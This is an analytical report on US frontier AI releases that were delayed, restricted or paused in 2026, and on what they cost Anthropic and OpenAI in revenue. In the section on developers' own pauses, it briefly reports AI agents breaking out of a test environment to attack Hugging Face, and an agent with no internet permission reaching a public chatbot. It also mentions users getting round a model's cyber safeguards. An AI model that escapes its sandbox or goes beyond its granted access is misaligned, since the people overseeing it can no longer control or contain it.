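# Delayed and restricted frontier AI releases: effects on developers' revenue and on competition with China

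## What was held back in 2026, by whom and for how long

American developers delayed, restricted or withdrew several frontier models in 2026. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The leading American ones come from Anthropic, which makes Claude, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google. All three companies sell access to their models, so a model that customers cannot buy brings in no money from them, and some customers may move to a competitor, possibly a Chinese one. The size of each effect depends on exactly what stopped, for whom and for how many days, but reporters used "pause" for quite different events.

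In a release hold, a developer withdraws a finished model from sale or never puts it on sale. An access limit is milder, because the developer still supplies the model, but only to approved customers or to people of certain nationalities. In a training pause, the developer stops or postpones building a new model but keeps selling its existing ones, so customers notice nothing until the date when the new model would have arrived. A de facto moratorium is a halt to releases that results from orders, requests or voluntary holds, without a law declaring one. Most of the dates needed to determine whether 2026 had such a moratorium are public.

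### Washington steps in

In spring Anthropic voluntarily restricted Claude Mythos to a limited group of customers because it worried that a model so good at finding software flaws would also help attackers. In June the company moved to a two-tier system, which the law firm Greenberg Traurig describes in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with safeguards, was open to general users. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted, and it was available to fewer customers.

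The arrangement lasted a few days. On 12 June Anthropic announced that the US government had directed it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. The Commerce Department issued the order as an export control directive because the government feared that users could get round Fable 5's safeguards and obtain help with cyberattacks. Export controls mostly govern what leaves the country, but they also cover "deemed exports", where a foreign national gains access to controlled technology inside the United States. The directive therefore applied to foreigners in America as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Greenberg Traurig call it the first known use of these powers on a particular frontier model.

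Americans could legally have kept access to both models, but Anthropic switched them off for everyone because it could not reliably sort users by nationality, as SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) explains. Many businesses reach Claude through their own software, which sends requests automatically from a sales platform or a coding tool. When a request comes from an American company, Anthropic cannot tell whether the employee behind it is American. The measure was legally an access limit, but in practice it became a release hold on both models. The rest of the range, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed on sale.

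The government and Anthropic disagree about whose decision this was. David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, said the White House had already asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix Fable 5 or take it down, and that Amodei had declined. Anthropic answered that the flaw was minor and that competing models had it too. Both accounts can be true. The government chose to act and how to do so, and the effect extended to American customers because of how Anthropic's product works.

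On 30 June Anthropic posted a notice, which Willison (2026) reproduces, that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and that access would start to return the next day. The first access was restored 19 days after the shut-off.

While Fable 5 was still unavailable, the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. On 24 June Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the administration wanted the model to go first to a short list of trusted partners, with the government approving access "customer by customer" during this preview. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to conversations with the White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy. It describes the request as the first time Washington had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch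 in advance. The concern was again that a capable model could help attackers.

A request is legally much weaker than a directive, but the difference was probably smaller in practice, since OpenAI had just watched the Commerce Department force a competitor's best models off the market and could guess what a refusal might bring. The White House also worked on more regular arrangements. An executive order provided for voluntary review of frontier models, and a White House plan for vetting them followed in August. Neither is a statute, and neither declared a halt to releases.

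### The developers' own pauses

OpenAI first paused training after AI agents it was testing in July broke out of their closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models on research computers wherever the work could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. Then, for two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. Reinforcement learning is the later stage of training, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from a score. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) dates this pause to late July, but OpenAI made it public only on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026).

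Between those dates, OpenAI separately held back one model, Astra. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, the highest danger level at issue in its internal rulebook, the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also promised more testing before any launch, which Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported as a slowed release.

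OpenAI's slowdown that summer outlasted its two-week pause in reinforcement learning. On 18 August, after the pause had ended, the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold and a significant number of Astra workloads had not restarted. OpenAI spoke of "great cost and delays to frontier research". Some of the cost is permanent. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring needs roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, so even the runs that resumed became more expensive.

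The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent with no permission to use the internet found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI disclosed it on 25 September. This pause was broader than the one in July. Micah Carroll, who leads the company's preparations for self-improving AI, wrote that "all inference for our most capable models remains stopped" (inference means running a model, as opposed to training it). "Remains" suggests that the halt began before the announcement. Kahn reports that OpenAI would not resume until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked the system again in tests.

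According to Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026), OpenAI released a new model, which it rated critical for cybersecurity, four days after announcing that it was suspending training. Le Recul, a small French site that checks AI companies' promises, presents the sequence as something of a scandal. When it published its account on 1 October, the suspension was still in force and had no end date. For the question of revenue, this is a clear example of a training pause that did not delay a sale.

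On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text and other data. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). If the company is not satisfied by January, it will wait longer. Amodei wrote that no incident prompted the decision, and *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage in full. Customers can still buy everything they could buy before the delay (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

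This may not have been a real sacrifice. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on the later stages of training anyway, and nobody outside the company can rule that out. Another commenter pointed to sacrifices that are harder to fake, above all the transfer of researchers. More than 100 technical employees, some very senior, are moving from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards. I find the transfer better evidence of a slowdown.

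 A late start also costs six weeks at the other end only if pretraining was the step that everything else was waiting for.

The same announcement included a hold that drew less attention but affects sales more directly. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that some launches slipped because Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers (programs that screen requests for signs of abuse) improve. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) describes the pause only as recent and adds that Anthropic also delayed the full internal use of one frontier model. Anthropic put Claude Fable 5.2 on general sale on 9 November, so the pause either started after that date, ended before it or allowed an exception.

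| Developer | What stopped | Who decided | Length | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General sale of Claude Mythos (access limit) | Anthropic | From spring | Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with safeguards, went on general sale in June |
| Anthropic | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers (release hold) | Commerce Department for foreign nationals; Anthropic for everyone else | 19 days, 12 June to 1 July | Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June |
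| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 beyond trusted partners (access limit) | Two White House offices, by request | A preview, from late June | The request foresaw a wider release after the preview |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release (training pause) | OpenAI | Two weeks, from late July | Training resumed under tighter controls; the largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Internal work on Astra below the new security standard; launch slowed | OpenAI | From 7 August | Work returned in stages; GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November |
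| OpenAI | Training and internal running of its most capable models (training pause) | OpenAI | From late September; still in force on 1 October | OpenAI gave no restart date and made the restart depend on a tested fix |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models (release hold) | Anthropic | Autumn, exact dates not public | Tied to better misuse classifiers |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model (training pause) | Anthropic | At least six weeks, November to January | Still running in early December |

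### Was it a moratorium?

Only the directive of 12 June had the force of law. It prompted Anthropic to make the plainest version of the charge that Washington was stopping AI releases altogether. The company warned that the government's standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" at every frontier developer.

The reasoning behind the warning was sound, but it described what would happen if the government applied its standard to every model, and the government did not. Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that other models on the market, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same weakness. If one narrow flaw is enough to take a model off the market, and every model has such flaws, then no model can stay on it. In practice, the government left GPT-5.5 alone, asked for a staggered launch of GPT-5.6 and let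 Fable 5 return within three weeks.

Three developers launched new flagships within about ten days in November, which is hard to reconcile with a moratorium of any kind. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). OpenAI followed in the middle of the month with GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. The independent tester Artificial Analysis noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* that it was the laboratory's fourth model in seven weeks.

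Critics have a stronger case on access limits. Mythos 5.2, the version of Fable 5.2 with lighter safeguards, is available only to organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research that apply for it. When Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in Artificial Analysis's ranking on 28 October, only selected users could try it. The public still got new models throughout the autumn, but not always the strongest version or on the first day. The training pauses stopped work on future models rather than releases, so they did not amount to a moratorium either. OpenAI released a new model during its second pause.

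### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei has also proposed slowing the whole industry, and readers can easily mistake his plan for a ban on new products. He set it out in two essays. The first, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, appeared in September and gave two reasons for alarm. AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of badly aligned agents might do once it was more capable. He proposed three steps:

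- Companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that someone can check whether promises are kept. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law would otherwise get in the way.
- Democratic governments seek an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

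He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk both reacted favourably. Karpf agreed that commercial competition was making the dangers worse, but he objected to letting the industry police itself and noted that the man proposing to set the pace ran the company that was winning the race.

The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), partly answers that objection by asking Congress for a law. It lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier in general. Amodei wants the federal rules to be mainly a minimum that states can add to, and wants companies to stay liable for harm even when they have complied. He still calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".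 Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees about the states and liability but considers even Anthropic's standard of safety far too low.

The speed limit is the most concrete of the five. It would require a developer that has trained a new frontier model to wait before using that model to help build the next one. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026) describes as a proposed legal restriction. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself as an experiment that it may extend. The Straits Times sees the shorter wait as a sign of investor pressure to keep up with competitors.

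If AI became so good at AI research that building a new model took almost no time, and each model needed its predecessor's help, a 90-day wait would allow about four generations a year, a 60-day wait about six, and a 14-day wait 26. A 14-day wait would hardly limit developers at the speed they work today, but it would still stop a model from starting on its successor the moment it was finished.

The speed limit restricts how a developer uses a new model in its own laboratory, but under that rule alone the company could start selling the model on the first day. The developer gives up two or three months of the new model's help with the next one. The second principle, testing and auditing, seems more likely to delay a sale, if a model that failed its tests had to stay off the market.

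## How a delayed release changes a developer's revenue

A developer that cannot sell a finished model loses what customers would have spent on it, minus what they spend on the developer's older models instead. This loss stops when the model goes on sale. The developer may also lose some customers permanently, and with them the revenue they would have brought in for as long as they stayed, so two delays of the same length can reduce revenue by very different amounts.

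### What a new top model adds

Developers charge businesses mostly by the token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word, and charge more for the tokens the model writes than for those the customer sends. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from enterprise customers on usage fees like these, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026; an S-1 is the prospectus a company files before it sells shares to the public). Usage fees are very exposed to a delayed release because they stop when customers stop sending requests. Subscription revenue reacts more slowly, because a person who pays a flat monthly fee for a chat assistant keeps paying the same amount without the new model unless they cancel.

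Large customers can also sign multi-year contracts that set a minimum spend in exchange for cheaper tokens. Anthropic wants more of these, but in June it had only about $10.8 billion of contracted sales left to deliver, less than three months' revenue at the time. Much of its other revenue comes from customers who can cut their use or leave with little or no notice.

Developers can buy access to Claude through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, among other places, according to the research firm Sacra. Anthropic counts everything the end customer pays there as its own revenue, even though the cloud company keeps part of it, as Rolfes (2026) points out in *Anthropic*, an analyst's note for PitchBook. If a delayed release reduces sales on those platforms, Anthropic therefore loses less money than the drop in its reported revenue.

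The most visible effect of a new top model is a higher price. Fable 5 costs $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 4.8 ($25). The bill for the same work less than doubles, because Fable 5 needs fewer tokens. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that running one standard set of tests cost $5,631 with Fable 5, 50% more than the $3,753 it cost with Opus 4.8.

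Customers seem willing to pay such premiums. *State of AI* (2026) analysed 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many developers' models, and found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more usage. This suggests that buyers put quality before price, but the comparison is between different models, so it cannot show what would happen if one developer changed its price.

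A better model also creates new spending, since customers use it for jobs that no earlier model could finish. It also gives existing customers less reason to try a competitor. This last effect is probably the hardest to measure, because developers can't observe which customers would have left without the new model.

### The loss from a short hold

For a hold of a few weeks, a simple formula covers most of this:

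L = d × r × (1 − s) + P

Here L is the lost revenue, d is the number of days the model is off the market, r is the daily revenue the model would have earned, s is the share of that revenue that shifts to the same developer's older models, and P is the value of the customers who leave for good.

In late May 2026, Rolfes put Anthropic's run rate (recent revenue, usually one month's, scaled up to a year) at $47 billion, or about $129 million a day. Suppose a company of that size is missing a model that would have earned 15% of its daily revenue, or $19.3 million a day, and that s is 0.7. Over 19 days, the length of the Fable 5 shut-off, the company would lose 19 × $19.3 million × 0.3, or about $110 million before P.

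The 15% is purely illustrative. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when Anthropic switched it off, far too short a time to show what it would have earned. The loss before P, in millions of dollars, changes with the two assumptions as follows:

| Share of daily revenue the model would have earned | s = 0.9 | s = 0.7 | s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12 | 37 | 61 |
| 15% | 37 | 110 | 184 |
| 30% | 73 | 220 | 367 |

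Even the largest of these figures is only about 3% of a quarter's revenue at that run rate.

The best evidence on how often customers switch developers comes from models that developers retire. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that software projects made when OpenAI, Anthropic or Google shut down a model they used. Among projects that named their new model, 68% to 74% stayed with the same developer, 8% switched to another, and a further 16% added a second developer. Projects whose software had broken were no more likely to switch than the others.

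That fits an s of about 0.7, but the figure for a hold is probably lower. Kim counted projects, whereas s is a share of money, and customers who fall back on an older model pay less. If 70% of the spending stays with the developer but the bill for the same work drops by a third, as the test costs for Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 suggest, s is a little under 0.5 and the loss in the example rises to about $195 million. Customers of a retired model can also usually move to a better one, while a hold sends them back to a worse one.

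Falling back takes time, too. Kim found that 94% of the projects had written the model's name directly into their code and so had to change it by hand. Of the repairs made after a shutdown, only 9% came within a week and 27% within a month. Paying businesses presumably react faster than open-source projects, and few can have built much on Fable 5 in three days. But if Washington withdrew a model that had been on sale for six months, s might be quite low for the first few weeks.

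A delay only postpones some purchases. A company that wants the new model to check its software for flaws can wait three weeks and then spend the same amount. The formula counts that spending as lost, so it overestimates the loss in such cases.

The same calculation works for an access limit if r covers only the customers who are shut out. If approved customers would have provided 40% of the model's revenue, the loss before P is 40% smaller than if the release were delayed for everyone.

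### Customers who do not come back

P is easy to leave out because nobody has a good estimate of it, but it can outweigh everything else. If a hold drove away customers worth one per cent of a $47 billion run rate, the developer would lose $470 million in the first year, more than four times the $110 million in the example.

The revenue a developer loses to a hold depends heavily on when the hold comes. *State of AI* grouped users by the month in which they first tried a model. Those who arrived around the launch of a model that could do something new were unusually likely to keep using it. About 40% of the May 2025 group for Claude 4 Sonnet and of the June 2025 group for Gemini 2.5 Pro were still active in the fifth month. Later arrivals left much faster. The study attributes this to customers building the first model that solves their problem into their systems, which leaves them little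 reason to switch. If so, a hold in the weeks after launch costs far more than an equally long one six months later, because a competitor may solve the problem first.

This evidence is suggestive at best. It uses 2025 data from one marketplace, where switching is unusually easy. The early users who stayed may also have been those with the most serious work, who would have stayed whenever they arrived.

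Large companies find it harder to switch developers because they have set up permissions, connections to other software and their own tests around one developer's models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* treats these switching costs as a main defence for the American developers. But the same paper mentions a startup, Lindy, that reportedly moved all its traffic away from Claude to save several million dollars. Consumers are even less tied to one developer. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of people who use chat assistants, found that active users had 2.83 assistants on average and only 17.6% used just one. The sample was small and tech-savvy, so the general public may be more loyal.

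A customer can also stay with a developer but spend less. The 16% of projects in Kim's study that added a second developer had not left the first, but they could now shift work away from it at any time. A government order gives customers another reason to use more than one developer, because it shows that a model can become unavailable without notice. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that government actions could reduce its revenue and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

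### If the whole growth path slips

The formula assumes that the rest of the business keeps growing while one model is held back. The upper bound instead assumes that growth depends entirely on new models, so a 60-day hold stops all growth for 60 days. Growth then resumes from the same level, leaving the company permanently 60 days behind.

Anthropic's revenue grew 45% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls "not good growth" by the company's standards. At that rate, a company that is 90 days late earns 1/1.45, or 69%, of what it would otherwise have earned in a quarter, a loss of about 31%. For a delay of d days, the share lost is 1 − 1.45^(−d/90), which is about 22% for 60 days and 7.5% for 19 days. At a $47 billion run rate, a 19-day delay loses nearly $900 million of a quarter's revenue, eight times the result of the first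 calculation. The company would lose the same share again in every later quarter until it caught up.

The result depends heavily on the growth rate. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, a newsletter post on the prospectus, that Anthropic's revenue had more than doubled in the quarter before. A 90-day delay costs half a quarter's revenue if revenue doubles every quarter, and 17% of it if growth is 20%. Anthropic expects its growth to slow, so the same delay should cost it a smaller share of a larger total revenue in future.

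The June order's effect on revenue was probably near the lower calculation. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) noted that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool and its fastest-growing product, ran on the Opus and Sonnet models, which the order did not cover. FutureSearch's central forecast for Anthropic's run rate in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion after the ban.

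The revenue lost to a hold moves towards the upper bound when the missing model is the one new customers want. After a hold of a few weeks, the developer can still launch its next model on the original date and return to its old revenue path. A hold of several months may delay that launch too, particularly if both models need the same safety fix. Mowshowitz blames the weak third quarter partly on how Claude compared in practice with competing models, and mentions a strong release from OpenAI. If that is right, a developer's growth can slow because competitors have better models, even when all of its own are on sale, and a long hold would widen that gap in quality.

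### Short lives and falling prices

A developer does not have long to earn money from a new model. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimate that all of OpenAI's products together brought in about $6 billion from August to December 2025, the four months in which GPT-5 was its leading model. About $2 billion was left after the cost of the computing needed to serve users. GPT-5 therefore did not earn back even the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI had spent on research and development in the four months before the launch.

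One paper compares frontier models to "rapidly-depreciating infrastructure". A 19-day delay would have cut GPT-5's time as the leading model by 15%, and a 60-day delay would have cut it by nearly half.

A developer loses every day of the hold if a competitor's model ends its own model's time at the top, because it can't control when that happens. If the developer's own next model is the one that takes over, it can launch that model later too and recover some of the lost sales. Sevilla and colleagues think competition ended GPT-5's time at the top, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months.

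Models keep earning revenue after they lose the lead, but that period is also getting shorter. Kim cites trackers that put the time from release to retirement at 6 to 12 months, down from 18 to 24 months.

The price of a given level of AI ability falls while a developer delays a release. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. At that pace, a given level of ability becomes 8% to 11% cheaper in 19 days and 23% to 32% cheaper in 60 days. On one science test, the price fell fastest for the highest scores, by a factor of 31 a year, compared with 1.7 for the lowest. A new model's abilities are therefore the most likely to fall quickly in price.

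*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found a similar trend in list prices. The median fell from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to less than $0.50 in early 2026, or by roughly a factor of four a year, although prices changed quite differently for expensive and cheap models.

Fable 5's own price would not necessarily have dropped by a tenth during the shut-off. Developers rarely change list prices, and Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the best models was rising by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Customers pay a lot for the best model, but soon pay much less for one that competitors can match. A delay therefore lowers the price a developer can charge mainly if competitors catch up before the model goes on sale.

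### Computing bills and scarce capacity

Developers rent most of their computing power years in advance, and delaying a release does not reduce what they owe. In *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Tully (2026) counts $630 billion of such deals for Anthropic and calculates that the company cannot cancel 70% of them by value. Parekh puts the total at about $800 billion. One contract, with SpaceX, costs $1.25 billion a month at full price, according to Rolfes. That is about $780 million every 19 days.

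When a developer's computing costs are fixed, lost revenue reduces its profit by almost the same amount. Rolfes estimates that Anthropic keeps only 15% to 25% of what its heaviest business users pay, after computing costs. Losing such a customer would normally cost Anthropic just that margin, because it would no longer have to pay for the customer's computing. But if Anthropic has already committed to pay for the chips and cannot use them for anything else, it loses almost everything the customer would have paid.

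A developer that delays a model can usually still use the chips that would have run it. When customers want more computing power than the developer can supply, those chips can run an older model. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) reported in March that developers needed more capacity to meet demand, and Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need more than it has already ordered.

If the new model sells at twice the older model's price per token but also needs twice the computing power, a chip earns the same running either one. The hold then does not reduce revenue before P, as long as there is unmet demand for the older model. If the new model sells at twice the price but needs no more computing power, each chip earns half as much during the hold as it would running the new model. Developers do not publish these ratios, so outsiders cannot tell which case is closer to the truth. Chips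 that nobody wants to rent for Opus can still go to research, but research brings in no revenue that month.

A hold on every developer at once would cost each of them much less than a hold on one. Customers would still spend somewhat less without the new model, so the first part of the formula would remain. But they would have no better model to switch to, so P would be close to zero. The delayed models would also keep their time at the top, because their successors would be late too. This works only if the hold covers every developer whose models customers would consider.

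### Why a training pause costs little now and more later

During a training pause d is zero, so the developer loses no revenue at first. It might even gain some if customers are waiting for capacity, because it can rent them some of the chips it had been using for a large training run. Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, against $2.4 billion on serving customers.

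The cost comes later, because today's research produces the models that the company will sell next year. *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a company with a gross margin of 50%. The company can use half of its computing power to serve customers, and the income pays for the other half, which it uses for research and for training next year's model. If research and training stop for six weeks, this year's sales stay the same, but next year's model may be six weeks late.

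From the day the new model would have gone on sale, a pause costs as much as a release hold of the same length starting that day. The company is larger by then, so the same delay costs more than it would have when the pause began. With the same illustrative numbers as before, a 42-day delay costs about $240 million at a run rate of $47 billion. If the launch would have come two quarters after the pause and revenue grows 45% in each quarter, the run rate roughly doubles and the same delay costs about $510 million. In the upper-bound case, where the whole growth path slips, the company loses about 16% of its revenue each quarter until it catches up.

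A pause may delay the release by less than its full length, since the developer may be able to shorten the later stages of training. The delay can also be longer than the pause if the developer has to repeat experiments or rebuild its systems before resuming.

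## What the 2026 holds cost Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's revenue beat its forecast in the quarter of the Fable 5 shut-off, and OpenAI's revenue grew by almost half in a quarter when it twice paused training. Neither company's revenue shows an obvious loss, but both were growing so fast that either could have lost a few hundred million dollars without it showing in a quarterly total.

| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | OpenAI's revenue | Holds and pauses |
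|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | – | – |
| Second | $11.6 billion | about $6.7 billion | Mythos limited from spring; Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off sale from 12 June to 1 July; GPT-5.6 limited from late June |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $10 billion | Two-week training pause at OpenAI from late July; Astra slowed from 7 August; second OpenAI pause from late September |

The two companies' figures are not directly comparable. Anthropic counts all sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share in some of these channels, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026) points out.

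### Anthropic's revenue around the June order

At the start of June, before the order, Anthropic expected its revenue to rise from $4.8 billion in the first quarter to $10.9 billion in the second, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* (2026). In August, Anthropic told investors that second-quarter revenue had passed $11.5 billion, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic's quarterly revenue passed $11.5bn, up more than 14-fold* (2026), which puts first-quarter revenue more exactly at $4.73 billion.

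The S-1 prospectus confirmed these early numbers. The first version, published on 26 October, showed revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). An amended version a week later showed $11.6 billion for the second quarter and $17.0 billion for the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The third-quarter figure replaces the $16.8 billion that Anthropic had given investors in October (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*). Revenue therefore grew about 47% from the second quarter to the third, slightly more than the 45% that commentators first calculated, but far less than the 144% growth of the quarter before.

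Almost all of the shut-off fell in the second quarter, when Anthropic's revenue came in $700 million above the forecast. This is only weak evidence that the order cost Anthropic little, because a forecast can easily miss by more than that cost when revenue is growing so fast. Anthropic's run rate rose from more than $9 billion in January to $47 billion in May, or by roughly half every month.

Anthropic's revenue run rate reached $65 billion in July, according to the Financial Times article *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Hammond, 2026). Before the order, Anthropic had told investors that the run rate would exceed $50 billion by the end of July. It beat that target, but the most optimistic investors had hoped for more than $80 billion. Revenue grew by about 18% a month between May and July, much more slowly than in spring.

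Hammond also makes the most direct claim about the order's effect, writing that Anthropic's revenue growth "took a hit in June", largely because of the government's decision, and has since rebounded. The article does not say how large the hit was, and its size cannot be calculated from public figures. A run rate of $47 billion means revenue of about $3.9 billion in May, which leaves about $7.7 billion of the quarter's revenue for April and June together. Without a figure for April, nobody outside the company can work out June's revenue.

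### What businesses paid for in June and July

The payments company Ramp's AI Index provides some of the detail missing from the quarterly totals. It uses bills and card payments from more than 70,000 American companies to estimate what share of businesses pay each AI developer. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) reports that in June, the month of the shut-off, Anthropic's share rose by 1.4 percentage points to 42.4%, while OpenAI's stayed almost flat at 39.5%. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports a further gain of 1.1 points for Anthropic in July, and *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports a gain of only about 0.3 points in August. Anthropic's share therefore grew faster during the hold than after it, which suggests that the order did not drive many businesses away altogether.

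The index could easily miss smaller losses, because a company that halves its spending on Claude still counts as a paying customer. *7月美国AI消费* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, notes that Ramp's customers tend to be smaller firms. The index is therefore weak evidence about the large accounts that matter most to Anthropic. It also covers only American businesses, although the order targeted foreign nationals.

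Ramp has more detailed figures on individual models from a product that tracks companies' daily token use. In July, the first month after the relaunch, Fable 5 accounted for 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on its models. The older Opus 4.8 accounted for 28% of the spending (figures reproduced in Willison 2026). By late August, Fable 5 still had about 11% of spending, and Opus 5, a cheaper model launched on 24 July, had already overtaken it. Analysts and investors told Hammond that the main reasons for Fable's limited share were its high price and the fact that older models could do most of the work businesses need.

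These figures are a better basis for estimating the direct loss than the illustrative 15% share in the earlier example. If Fable 5 would have brought in 11.4% of a $47 billion run rate, and customers moved 70% of that spending to older Claude models, Anthropic lost about $84 million over the 19 days. If they moved only half, it lost about $140 million. Either loss is around 1% of the quarter's revenue.

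This small estimate is consistent with the Financial Times account. At the average pace between May and July, Anthropic's revenue would have risen by about $690 million from May to June. Losing $84 million to $140 million would have cut that increase by an eighth to a fifth. Investors who follow monthly growth would notice this, even though it barely changes quarterly revenue.

The estimate may be too low, because the shut-off could have reduced Fable 5's later popularity. The model lost most of its first three weeks, when new users are probably most likely to stay. It came back just as OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, and its price changed several times during July. But the companies in Ramp's token data are more technical than its usual sample, and Ramp thinks real adoption of Fable was probably even lower.

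Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (2026) shows a much larger swing, based on card payments by customers of Slash, a financial services company. Its index of AI spending fell from 782 in May to 474 in June, then rose to 990 in July. Anthropic's share of the spending rose from 48% in June to 68% in July, so payments to Anthropic roughly tripled once Fable 5 was back.

The drop in Slash's index matches the timing of the shut-off almost too closely, but its size doesn't fit Anthropic's second-quarter revenue. If Anthropic's revenue had fallen by 39% from May to June, as the index did, the company would have needed about $5.3 billion in April to reach its quarterly total, far more than it earned in May. Slash warns that its monthly figures are volatile because they mix subscriptions, usage bills and occasional large charges from big customers. Many usage bills also arrive after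 the usage, so some of June's payments were for work done in May.

### Why Anthropic's growth slowed after the hold

The weak third quarter came directly after the order, but the order could have slowed growth that quarter only through lasting effects, such as customers who never came back. A loss confined to June would have made third-quarter growth look better by lowering the total that investors measured it against. If the order cost $100 million in June, it raised third-quarter growth by about one percentage point.

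Most of the slowdown also seems to have come well after Fable 5 returned. July's run rate of $65 billion works out to about $5.4 billion of revenue for the month, which leaves about $11.5 billion of the quarter's revenue for August and September. That averages $5.8 billion a month, or $69 billion a year, about 6% above July. This calculation is rough, because Anthropic may have based the July run rate on the last weeks of the month, when revenue was highest. In that case, growth would have been weaker in July and somewhat stronger afterwards, though still slower than in early summer.

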